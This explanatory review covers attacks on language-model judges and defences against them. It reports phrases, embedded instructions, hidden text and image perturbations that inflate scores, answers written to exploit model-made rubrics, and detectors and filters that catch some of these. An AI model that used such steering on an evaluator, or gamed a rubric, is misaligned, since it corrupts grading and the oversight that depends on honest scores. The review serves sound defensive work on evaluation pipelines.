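The last column uses a cautious score that Wang, Zhang and Choi tested. It is the lowest mark at which the probability of that mark or a lower one reaches 1%. In this example, the push would have to exceed 9 to raise this score. With this score, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with human preferences 79.2% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 81.5% with the expected score and 71.9% with the written mark.

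Wang, Zhang and Choi tested the cautious score for accuracy but did not test whether it resists steering. Using this score would also make sabotage easier, since any text that raised the probability of "1" to 1% would drop the score to 1.

### Scores from a model's internal activations

A developer can also bypass the output probabilities and read a score from the model's activations, the internal vectors it computes for each token. The usual tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in one vector. Girrbach and colleagues trained probes on pairs of better and worse answers. For Qwen3 14B, whose expected scores had done badly, a probe picked the preferred answer 78% of the time. But the probe's scores for single answers correlated less with reference ratings than the model's written ratings did (0.48 against 0.53 on average).

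A linear probe has the same form as the scoring layer of a reward model, so its form alone gives no reason to expect it to resist steering. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added seven kinds of misleading cue to answers, such as a claim that most reviewers disliked the answer, while keeping the content the same. In three open models, they found a direction in which each kind of cue moved the activations. Moving the activations of a clean answer in that direction reproduced the biased scores, and moving those of an altered answer back mostly restored the original scores. Random movements of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

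In principle, a developer could use the reverse movement to correct scores, but they would need to know which cue was present, because the direction for one kind of cue had less than half the effect when the researchers used it for another. The researchers present the experiment as a test of what causes the biased scores, not as a method of removing bias.

The activations are more promising as a warning of steering. Xu, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear model to predict when a cue would lower a score by at least one point out of ten. On three benchmarks not used in training, it reached an AUC of 0.82, meaning that it correctly ranks a lowered score against a fair one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model given only the text reached 0.63. Detecting the cue was much easier, with an AUC of about 0.97, but many cues left the score unchanged. The predictor also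 learned only from lowered scores, whereas most people who steer a judge want higher ones.

A judge's activations can reveal other weaknesses before it answers. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used activations from four judges to predict which verdicts would change when the order of two answers was swapped. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained similar probes to recognise when an AI agent has read an injected instruction. Such a probe could flag essays for human review, but the work on agents does not show how well it would do this.

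### Which models provide probabilities?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read both its probabilities and its activations. Access to probabilities from commercial models varies. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for GPT-4.1 in the anchoring experiment, but Raina and colleagues had to use written scores for GPT-3.5 because its service did not provide log-probabilities.

Decision models are another option, but only for a fixed set of answers. In October 2026, OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, listed decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity and Cloudflare.

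Subramanian asked Claude and GPT-5.6 to write a probability along with their verdict. This method works with any chat model, but the number is ordinary generated text, and the judged text could contain an instruction to give a high one.

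## Does comparing two texts resist steering better than scoring one?

A school that doesn't trust its judge's marks could instead show the judge two essays at a time, ask which is better, and rank the class by the results. Studies disagree about whether this makes steering harder. In one experiment, short added phrases pushed scores close to the maximum but barely affected comparisons. In another, a change of tone reversed about a third of comparisons but far fewer of the preferences derived from scores.

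### Phrases that raise scores

Raina and colleagues used two collections of texts that people had already rated, one with 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 articles and the other with 6 possible replies to each of 60 conversations. Their main judge was FlanT5-xl, a small model with 3 billion parameters. They searched an English word list for the word that most raised the judge's rating when added to the end of a text, then searched for the best word to add next, up to four words in total. They needed one phrase that worked on every text, so they searched with a fifth of the articles and conversations and tested on the rest. They ran separate searches for scoring and for comparison.

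Scores are expected scores on a scale of 1 to 5, and comparison results are averaged over both orders of the two texts. Without an added phrase, a text wins 50% of its comparisons on average, and its average rank is 8.5 among 16 summaries or 3.5 among 6 replies. The table shows the effect of the four-word phrases.

| Quality being judged | Average score | Win probability with phrase | Average rank by score | Average rank by comparison |
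|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 → 4.74 | 51.3% | 1.03 | 7.96 |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 → 4.35 | 57.1% | 1.71 | 6.32 |
| Replies, overall | 2.93 → 4.63 | 53.9% | 1.07 | 3.16 |

Scores and win probabilities have different units, but ranks allow a direct comparison. The phrase moved almost any summary to first place when the judge scored overall quality, but only up about half a place when the judge compared summaries. The gain under scoring was large partly because the scores without the phrase were close together. The 16 summarising systems averaged between 3.61 and 3.79, so a summary that gained a full point passed nearly all its rivals.

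FlanT5-xl's judgments of summaries also correlated much better with human ratings when it compared them (0.55) than when it scored them (0.25). But for replies the correlations were similar, at 0.39 for comparing and 0.36 for scoring, and scoring was still far easier to steer, so accuracy can't fully explain why comparing resists steering better.

The search may have missed better phrases for comparisons. Its three-word phrase raised the win probability to 54.5%, but adding a fourth word lowered it to 51.3%. A different search method, starting from the four-word phrase, improved the average rank only from 7.96 to 7.88. The scoring phrases did not always work on other models. The one for overall summary quality raised Llama-2-7B's average score from 3.74 to 4.44 but lowered GPT-3.5's from 3.76 to 3.52. Because of the cost, GPT-3.5 made no comparisons, so the experiment does not show whether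 the largest judge would have resisted steering better when comparing than when scoring.

### Rewrites that win comparisons

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how changes in style affect judges' preferences. They took answers by six older chatbots to the questions in MT-Bench, a standard benchmark, and recorded which of two answers each judge preferred. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, telling it to keep all factual claims unchanged, even wrong ones. They counted a flip when the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

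In the pairwise version, the judge compared the two answers in both orders and could declare a tie. In the pointwise version, it scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, and the answer with the higher score counted as the preferred one. The table shows the flip rates, averaged over the three styles.

| Judge | Comparisons | Preferences from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% |
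| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% |

The larger judges were no more resistant than the small ones. The three styles had nearly the same effect on comparisons, with flip rates of 35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%. This is odd if tone caused the flips, since claims of quality, flattery and appeals to authority usually differ in their effects. The experiment had no neutral rewrite as a control, so some flips may have occurred only because a stronger model had reworded the answer.

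A second test had a firmer standard of quality, because software could check whether each answer followed three required formatting rules. When an answer that broke one or two rules was made more assertive, judges comparing two answers picked the better one much less often, while their scores stayed about as accurate as before.

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) had found a similar weakness using 319 pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction and the other only looks better. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer in these pairs and in 358 ordinary pairs.

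| Judge | Misleading pairs, scores | Misleading pairs, comparisons | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 89% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 90% | 94% |

On misleading pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo's comparisons were worse than guessing. Comparing did worse than scoring by 16 percentage points for this judge but by only 2 for GPT-4o, so the disadvantage may mostly affect weaker judges. On ordinary pairs, comparing was more accurate than scoring for all four judges.

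Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong comparisons. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the bad answer but chosen it anyway. When the judge had to assess each answer separately in writing before comparing them, accuracy on misleading pairs rose from 36% to 54% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 68% to 78% for GPT-4o mini.

### How both results can hold

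Suppose two essays have qualities of 3.6 and 3.8. A judge that compares them picks the one that seems better, and a judge that grades them rounds each quality to a whole number. The author of the weaker essay now adds words that make it seem better than it is.

| Weaker essay | Push | Apparent quality | Winner against the 3.8 essay | Weaker essay's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | None | 3.6 | The 3.8 essay | 4 |
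| 3.6 | 0.3 | 3.9 | The steered essay | 4 |
| 3.6 | 1.5 | 5.1 | The steered essay | 5 |
| 2.4 | None | 2.4 | The 3.8 essay | 2 |
| 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.7 | The 3.8 essay | 3 |

A push of 0.3 reverses the comparison between the close essays but leaves both with a grade of 4. A push of 1.5 also changes the grade. For the much weaker essay in the last two rows, a push of 0.3 raises the grade but doesn't reverse the comparison. A push reverses a comparison when it is larger than the gap between the texts, and changes a grade when it carries the text over a rounding boundary.

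This could explain why small changes of tone flip many direct comparisons but few preferences derived from scores. It doesn't explain the results for learned phrases, because an effect large enough to raise a text's grade by a full point should also make that text win most comparisons with texts of similar quality. Those phrases must have had a smaller effect when the judge compared two texts.

Raina and colleagues offer a plausible reason. To raise a score, the phrase only has to make a high number more likely, but to win a comparison it has to make its own text look better than whatever text stands beside it. A confident tone may sway comparisons more than scores, because it stands out more next to a plainer answer. The results on misleading pairs support this, because scoring still did better than comparing when Jeong and colleagues used expected scores, which are not rounded. So comparing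 may protect against a phrase that exploits the scoring scale but also make a judge more sensitive to differences in style.

### What happens to ties

Judges rarely declare ties when they compare two answers, even when they are allowed to. For answers that followed the formatting rules equally well, Tripathi and colleagues found that judges scoring each answer separately gave equal scores in 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge, but judges comparing the answers declared ties only 2% to 7% of the time. Even a slight preference for a confident tone can therefore decide the result when two answers are equally good.

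Ties also make the flip rates hard to compare. With whole-number grades, a losing text is at least one grade behind. An increase of less than one point can raise it by at most one grade, so at best it ties, and Tripathi and colleagues counted only outright wins as flips. The 9% therefore excludes texts that tied because of their tone, although these would win half the time if the software broke ties at random.

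It is also unclear how they treated pairs that had equal scores before the rewrite and so had no losing answer. If half the pairs started as ties and were counted as unflipped, an overall flip rate of 9% would mean that 18% of the other pairs flipped. The tie rates of 85% to 93% come from the formatting test, so they can't be used to correct the MT-Bench figures. A clearer test would report wins, ties and losses separately, before and after the rewrite.

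Picking a winner is sometimes right even when two answers get equal scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs by scoring each answer and by comparing the two. It gave equal scores in 59.8% of pairs but declared ties in 3.9% of comparisons. In 3,662 pairs with equal scores, the reference ratings favoured one answer, and GPT-5's comparisons agreed with them 78.5% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 66% for small differences in quality to 94% for large ones. A school that used equal scores to avoid steering would also lose information about these differences.

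The winner can also depend on chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times each. The two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the judges kept choosing winners. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's usual verdict for that pair. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so answer order may explain some of this variation.

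### Tests on newer judges

No published experiment seems to have had the leading models of late 2026 both score and compare the same steered texts. Tests that used only comparison show that small, irrelevant differences can still change which answer a model picks. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) added source labels and other citation-like features to one of two answers with the same content. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 86% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47%, although a tie was allowed and would have been correct. Extra length did not explain the effect, and source labels alone produced much of it.

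When the answer with citations was wrong and the plain one was right, the judges chose correctly at least 93% of the time. This fits the small model above, in which a modest bias decides a close comparison but can't outweigh a large difference in quality. Telling the judges to ignore citations removed the preference, but some versions of this instruction also led them to declare ties where human annotators had agreed that one answer was better.

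*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested speech judges with both methods. Adding a second of silence to each end of a recording hardly changed the scores from a judge called UniSRM. But when UniSRM compared the padded recording with the original, its preference for the padded one was 0.069, where 0.5 would mean no preference. Other judges gave mixed results or many ties. Across several judges, comparisons also revealed a preference for louder speech that often barely showed in the scores.

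Comparing two texts does not reliably stop embedded instructions from working either. When the small model Qwen3.5-4B compared answers, Subramanian's note to the evaluator reversed most of its correct verdicts.

### What swapping the order corrects

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, compared 12 AI systems with a fixed baseline in both orders. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The advantage varied between systems, reaching 25 points for one, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct it, and each pair needs to be compared in both orders.

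Suppose a judge compares two equally good essays, one of which contains a steering sentence. Being placed first raises an essay's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, and the steering sentence adds 5 percentage points. The steered essay then has a 65% chance of winning when it comes first and a 45% chance when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 55%, which cancels the position effect but not the steering, because the sentence is in the essay both times.

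Under a stricter rule, an essay would win only if the judge picked it in both orders. At temperature 0, the judge would pick whichever essay came first, so the result would be a tie. If the sentence added 15 points instead of 5, the steered essay's chances would be 75% and 55%, and it would win in both orders. The stricter rule therefore blocks only a push smaller than the position effect, and it also turns real differences of that size into ties.

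Swapping doesn't seem to be the main reason comparisons resisted the learned phrases. Raina and colleagues repeated their search with the steered summary always in first place, so the phrase no longer had to work in both positions. In the best result they report, the steered summary's average rank improved from 8.50 to 6.17, still far from the 1.03 reached with scores.

Swapping the order of the answers is still necessary with newer judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50% for 21 judges. The difference was 19 percentage points for Qwen 3 8B, more than 5 for GPT-5.4, 4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a small average difference can hide large effects in opposite directions. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs in one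 dataset when the order changed.

### What follows for rankings

Many of these contradictions do little harm to a ranking. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six judges compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. On the readability task, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the quarter of pairs closest in readability and 96% of the quarter furthest apart. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 22% of all pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with human ratings (0.68 and 0.69). Mistakes between texts of very different quality matter more because they move a text far from its correct rank.

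Steering favours the same text in every comparison, so more comparisons don't average it out as they would random inconsistency. In a hypothetical class of 30 essays with an average quality of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, steering that raised an essay's apparent quality by 0.3 would move an essay of quality 3.6 past about 7 others, but an essay of quality 2.8 past only about 2. If steering added 1.5 instead, the better essay would probably reach the top, and the weaker one would pass about 24 others.

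With whole-number grades, about 19 of the 30 essays would get a 4, and the essay of quality 3.6 would keep that grade after a push of 0.3. This helps only if the school doesn't need to separate those 19 essays. If it has to choose five for a prize, it needs another way to rank them, and if it used expected scores, small pushes could change the ranking again.

Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive and recalculated their Elo ratings, which estimate strength from wins and losses, as in chess. The chatbots climbed sharply when the judge compared answers, but much less when the wins and losses came from scoring each answer separately.

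Different judges agree more when they compare texts than when they score them one at a time. Anand estimated how reliably a single judge could rank systems given unlimited questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The estimate was 0.99 for comparisons and between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the questions, for scores from six current judges. However, judges that all give higher ratings to citations or confident prose would also agree, so this agreement is not evidence that comparisons resist steering.

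Comparing texts in pairs quickly increases the number of calls to the judge. Scoring 30 essays takes 30 calls, but comparing every pair in both orders takes 870. A school could avoid most of these calls by comparing each essay with one fixed essay that just deserves to pass. That essay would then act as a cutoff, and text that steers the judge only a little would be enough to pass any essay slightly below it.

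## Do rubrics, written reasoning or warnings protect the score?

A rubric should make it harder to win marks with general praise. Suppose the student who wrote about cars in the city centre mentions that a teacher liked the essay. That remark can influence a judge that gives one overall mark. But if a rubric tells the judge to look for a clear position, two relevant examples and a reply to the other side, the remark provides none of them. Developers also tell judges to reason in writing before scoring, or warn them to ignore irrelevant material. All three defences are easy to add because they only change the prompt.

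### What more criteria can average out

Write the judge's score on criterion j as

sⱼ = qⱼ + bⱼ + εⱼ

where qⱼ is the mark the essay deserves, bⱼ is the shift that steering causes and εⱼ is noise. If the noise is independent from one criterion to the next, with standard deviation σ, averaging m criteria reduces it to σ/√m. But if steering adds the same amount b to every criterion, the average also rises by b, however many criteria there are. With σ = 0.5 and b = 0.3, going from one criterion to nine cuts the noise from 0.5 to 0.17 and leaves the shift at 0.3.

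The lower noise from using more criteria even makes steering more dependable. If two essays are equally good and one gains 0.3 from steering, that essay scores higher 66% of the time with one criterion and 90% with nine.

A rubric dilutes a shift that affects only some criteria. If the added words raise k of the m scores by b, the average rises by kb/m, so raising one of nine scores by 0.3 adds only about 0.03 to the average. The shift is most likely to be limited to some criteria when each criterion concerns something the judge can find in the text and the judge scores each one in a separate call. But when GPT-4 gave several scores in one reply, they were almost perfectly correlated.

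Splitting the marking into separate calls doesn't protect the score if the steering text reaches all of them. GPT-4.1 marked the Estonian essays in nine separate calls, yet one embedded instruction raised the total by about 0.7 points per criterion. The five-criterion rubric that Wanjura and colleagues used didn't protect GPT-4o mini's scores either.

### Does the judge follow the criteria?

A criterion can protect the score only if the judge applies it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, applies medical criteria written by clinicians. For each of 493 criteria, another model wrote one answer meant to meet it and one meant to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as it should between the two answers in only 37.7% of the pairs.

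The researchers then reversed the criteria without changing the answers. The judge changed its verdict on only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. Some of the reversed criteria and answers may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them. Still, this judge often seems to have given the same verdict whatever the criterion required, and a longer rubric would do little to protect such a judge. Larger judges may do much better.

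### Order and labels

The layout of a rubric also affects scores. Li and colleagues had five judges score the same answers from 1 to 5 at temperature 0, changing only the order of the score descriptions or the labels for the scores. The table shows the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers.

| Judge | Listed from 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters for numbers | Roman numerals |
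|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |

Most changes were one point, and many probably involved answers near the boundary between two marks. On a smaller dataset, Roman numerals changed 52% of Qwen3-32B's scores.

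A judge can also favour a score because of where its description appears in the rubric. Xu and colleagues rotated the score descriptions so that each appeared equally often in each of five positions. A judge with no position preference would then choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%), while GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference. When several answers competed, changing only the order of the descriptions changed the winner on 15% to 41% of prompts. The order of the criteria also affected scores when one prompt covered several of them.

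Averaging over a few random orders reduces the problem. Among judges whose agreement with human raters improved, three orders gave about two thirds of the gain from ten. Like swapping the order of two answers, averaging does not reduce how much text in the judged input can steer the score.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which detailed rubrics helped judges on reasoning tasks but hurt them on coding tasks when some criteria were irrelevant.

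### The same texts with and without a rubric

Nobody appears to have published the obvious experiment, which is to score texts containing added praise or embedded instructions both with and without a rubric. Two studies come close.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, used 1,056 pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. On the original pairs, adding a rubric changed the accuracy of six judges by between −0.25 and +3.28 percentage points. The researchers then had a model rewrite the weaker answers to exploit the rubric or a reference answer without changing their meaning. They report that adding either aid lowered accuracy on the rewritten answers. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy, for example, rose 4.74 points with reference answers on the original pairs but fell 1.66 points with them on the rewritten ones. Because the rewrites targeted the aids being tested, the experiment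 is better evidence about writers who know the rubric than about the effect of a stray line of praise.

Gao and colleagues compared a minimal prompt with one that included a detailed rubric. GPT-4o scored answers from two versions of a small Llama model, one trained on 50 clean answers and the other on 50 answers with biasing features such as extra length. The table shows how much higher the version trained on clean answers scored, on a 10-point scale.

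| Questions | Minimal prompt | Rubric prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| GPQA | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| JudgeLM validation set | 0.40 | 1.17 |

Gao and colleagues describe the penalty for biased answers as stable across prompts, but by this measure it shrank on one set and grew a lot on the other two. The growth could mean that the rubric helped GPT-4o give less weight to style. But the rubric prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the two models' answers may have differed in real quality. The rubric also lowered GPT-4o's scores for both versions, so fewer answers, biased or not, would have passed an unchanged cutoff.

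### When the rubric itself rewards a bad answer

A rubric can also be wrong, and developers increasingly have language models write a separate one for each task. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested such model-written rubrics in *ImpossibleRubrics*, using questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer, so an honest reply has to say that the evidence is insufficient.

One task was to give a single percentage for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, using evidence that included no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, reasoning that no trials means no probability. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

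Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such tasks. For each rubric, Claude Opus 5 wrote an answer meant to exploit it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored that answer and an honest one. Opus 5 also checked the exploiting answer against a list of permitted and forbidden claims. An exploit succeeded if the answer broke these rules and scored at least as high as the honest one. This happened on 8% to 26% of the tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubric.

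The researchers also used 45 hard tasks, chosen because rubrics from at least two of three models had already failed on them. The table includes a second set of rubrics, written after the researchers added a sentence asking for criteria that reward faithful use of the evidence.

| Rubric writer | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks | 45 hard tasks, with added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% | 22% |
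| GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% | 49% |

The added sentence may have helped, but only Sonnet's improvement was statistically significant, and only before correcting for the three comparisons.

A generic rubric that rewarded decisive answers and penalised hedging failed on 64% of the hard tasks. Seven of the eleven models wrote task-specific rubrics that failed more often than that. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from specific criteria exactly which unsupported claim to make. This complicates the case for rubrics, since specific criteria are supposed to keep empty praise from raising the score. But the rubrics from the other four models, Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, failed less often than the generic one.

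Rubrics built directly from the lists of permitted and forbidden claims failed on none of the 45 tasks, but the checker used the same lists, which partly guarantees that result. The failure rates also depend heavily on the checker. With the same rubrics, answers and scores, Opus 5 counted exploits on 33% of the hard tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 67% and GPT-5.6-sol on 76%.

The rubrics worked much better when nobody was trying to exploit them. In a small test on 18 of the hard tasks, a model that never saw the rubric wrote five answers to each. On 13 tasks, at least one answer was honest, and the top-scoring answer was honest on all 13 of those. A rubric can therefore rank ordinary answers well and still fail against an author who has read it.

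### Repairing a rubric before using it

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for such gaps in advance in *Rubric Armor*. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task, and a second call to the model confirms that the fault is real and serious. The model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if it lowers the bad answer's score and a final review approves the new criteria. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the original rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks where the answer places Paris.

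Across nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. The number of criteria hardly changed, averaging 4.36 before and 4.66 after on one benchmark, so the gain came from better criteria. When the model described possible faults without writing out a bad answer, accuracy was only 71.7%.

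Models trained with the repaired rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that controlled for length or style. Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The same model serves as attacker, critic and repairer, so a fault it can't recognise stays in the rubric. The repairs address missing or vague criteria, and would not stop a judge from giving credit for praise on a criterion that is already clear.

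### A trial of reasoning and a warning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested the other two defences against low prior scores, using GPT-4.1 and a single summary. One version of the prompt required the judge to analyse each criterion before scoring. Another told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. They collected 100 scores without a revision record and 100 with each of four prior scores from 1.0 to 3.9.

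| Prompt | Average without record | Average with record | Shift | Effect of one extra point in the prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | +0.27 |
| Written reasoning | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | +0.51 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.01 |

Neither defence reduced the shift. Reasoning made it larger by raising the score without the record, while the score with the record stayed almost the same. With the warning, it no longer mattered whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, but the record still lowered the summary's score by nearly half a point. A developer who only compared high and low prior scores would have concluded that the warning worked. The warning also lifted the average with the record just above the pass mark of 4, but only because it raised the judge's scores overall.

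The warning worked better on the compliance labels. The table shows results with and without a wrong label in the prompt for the 219 messages that the company's classifier had labelled correctly. The last column counts verdicts that changed from correct to the supplied label.

| Prompt | Correct without label | Correct with wrong label | Switched to wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3% | 68.5% | 17 of 167 |
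| Written reasoning | 68.0% | 62.6% | 20 of 149 |
| Warning | 74.4% | 74.4% | 7 of 163 |

The average loss of accuracy disappeared with the warning, although the 95% interval still includes a loss of up to 5 percentage points. Seven correct verdicts switched to the wrong label, but corrections to other verdicts offset these errors.

The warning only partly remedied the label's effect on the 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong. When GPT-4.1 saw the label, it corrected 11.3% of them without the warning and 22.5% with it. It corrected 29.7% when it saw the warning but no label. With reasoning, it corrected 22.5% when it saw the label and 36.9% when it didn't.

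This trial covered only one model, one summary, one company's messages and one wording of each defence. The warning also named the exact fields to ignore, which a school can't do for an essay because it doesn't know what the student will write.

### Warnings against persuasion

Hwang and colleagues tried a more general warning on Qwen2.5-14B, telling it to ignore attempts at persuasion in flawed maths solutions. The warning reduced the effect of some remarks, such as the appeal to pity and the mention of the judge's earlier approvals, but did little against appeals to the judge's values or the author's effort. Step-by-step reasoning tended to increase the remarks' effect, because the judge often included the persuasive remark in its justification. The differences are small, since no remark had raised the judge's average score on these problems by more than 1.8% to begin with.

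Reasoning may help more when it makes the judge examine the work itself. It did when Jeong and colleagues had judges assess each answer in writing before comparing the two. But in *Curse of Knowledge*, although the reasoning models were usually more accurate than ordinary models on the original pairs, they were more vulnerable to answers written around the rubric or reference.

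## What else reduces steering, and how should a pipeline be tested?

Deleting an earlier score from the prompt is more reliable than warning the judge to ignore it, since a warning leaves the score in place. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend deletion wherever the workflow allows it. In a system that revises a text until it passes, the software can store the record of earlier rounds and send the judge only the current draft. If an earlier mark is informative, like the teacher's 3, the software can average it with the judge's mark afterwards, using a weight that the school chooses. The developer can also leave out authors' names, institutions and anything else that earns no marks under the rubric.

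The judge should receive only the text that a human reader would see. A document file can contain words that don't appear on the page, and software that extracts the text may pass them to the judge. To prevent this, a developer can turn each page into an image and extract the text from that. This removes all hidden text, but not a visible instruction like the one at the end of the student's essay.

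Images can also steer the judges that look at them. In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026) changed the pixels of figures in scientific papers too slightly for a person to notice. Three small open models raised their scores by 10 to 14 points on average, out of a possible 80 across eight criteria. Resizing and compressing the figures before judging reduced the gain to between 7 and 10 points.

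### Filters and detectors

Other defenses alter or screen the judged text, or mark it off in the prompt. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested seven of them against 15 kinds of attack, with a small open model as the judge and 30 translations per attack. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the judge's score by more than it raised an automatic metric of the translation's quality. Four of the defenses try to stop the attack from working.

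| Measure | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Altered tokenization | 17% |
| Delimiters around the text | 61% |
| Task repeated after the text | 63% |
| Warning in the prompt | 61% |

Altered tokenization splits words into different tokens, which disrupts attacks that rely on an exact sequence. Two attacks still succeeded, one in 100% of cases and the other in 90%. The 17% figure depends on the correction for quality. Without that correction, the average score change was +0.7 points out of 10 with altered tokenization and about −2 points with each of the other three measures, so it is uncertain whether altered tokenization works best. The researchers also cite earlier evidence that altered tokenization can make a model less accurate on honest texts.

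The remaining three measures were detectors. One used a language model to judge whether a text was an attack, and it was right 66% of the time. The other two flagged texts with high perplexity, meaning those that a language model predicts poorly, and did no better than guessing. The reported precision and recall imply that the first detector flagged 10 of the 30 honest texts and the perplexity detectors flagged 17 and 18. The first detector also caught only 4 of 30 texts from a method that repeatedly refines the answer itself. That method is closer to suggestion than to an embedded instruction.

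Long documents make detection harder. When Zhao and colleagues had a language model check whole papers, it flagged every attacked paper and every clean one. They did better by splitting each paper into short passages, finding the passages most similar to known attacks, and asking a language model whether any of these was an active instruction. This method caught 93% of the attacked papers without flagging a clean one. It also found the instructions in all 17 real papers that the researchers checked, while a GPT-4o detector found 11. The passage method caught every attack that was reworded to look unfamiliar, but in that test it also flagged 5% of the clean papers.

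Even a 5% false-alarm rate is a problem when few authors cheat. Suppose 1% of 10,000 essays contain an instruction, and a detector flags 93% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 93 essays with an instruction and 495 without one, so 84% of the flagged essays are honest. A flag is therefore a reason for a teacher to read the essay, but not to fail it.

In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested automatic rejection by giving the lowest rating to every paper that an off-the-shelf detector flagged. Only 10.6% of the papers that deserved rejection were accepted, but 88.1% of those that deserved acceptance were rejected. The papers in this test contained injected passages, so the 88.1% is not a false-alarm rate for papers without them.

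A more basic limit, shown in *AdvJudge-Zero*, is that even a strict filter can leave a judge easy to fool. Li and colleagues simulated such a filter by discarding every attack string that contained a special symbol, a marker of a speaker's role, a reference to the model answer or a verdict word. Omni-Judge's false-positive rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, but Qwen3-30B's fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text also worked on it. One everyday phrase of agreement, submitted in place of an answer, passed on 50% to 87% of the questions, depending on the set.

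A filter works only when steering text looks different from honest text. Omni-Judge was vulnerable mostly to odd formatting, which a filter can delete with little effect on honest answers. But Qwen3-30B was vulnerable to words that honest authors also use, so a filter strict enough to remove them would damage honest answers.

Vo and colleagues saw a similar divide with their language-model filter. It cut GPT-OSS-20B's false-positive rate on passages with an English instruction from 69% to 25%, close to the 22% for unaltered passages. But it usually left added query words in place, because they did not look like an attack. A version told to look for query words removed nearly all of them, but some reworded queries still got through. Natural-sounding but irrelevant text also got through. When that text was in English, Qwen3-32B's false-positive rate was 35%, compared with 26% for unaltered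 passages. Praise and a confident tone would be at least as hard to filter, since many honest essays contain them.

### Training the judge on its failures

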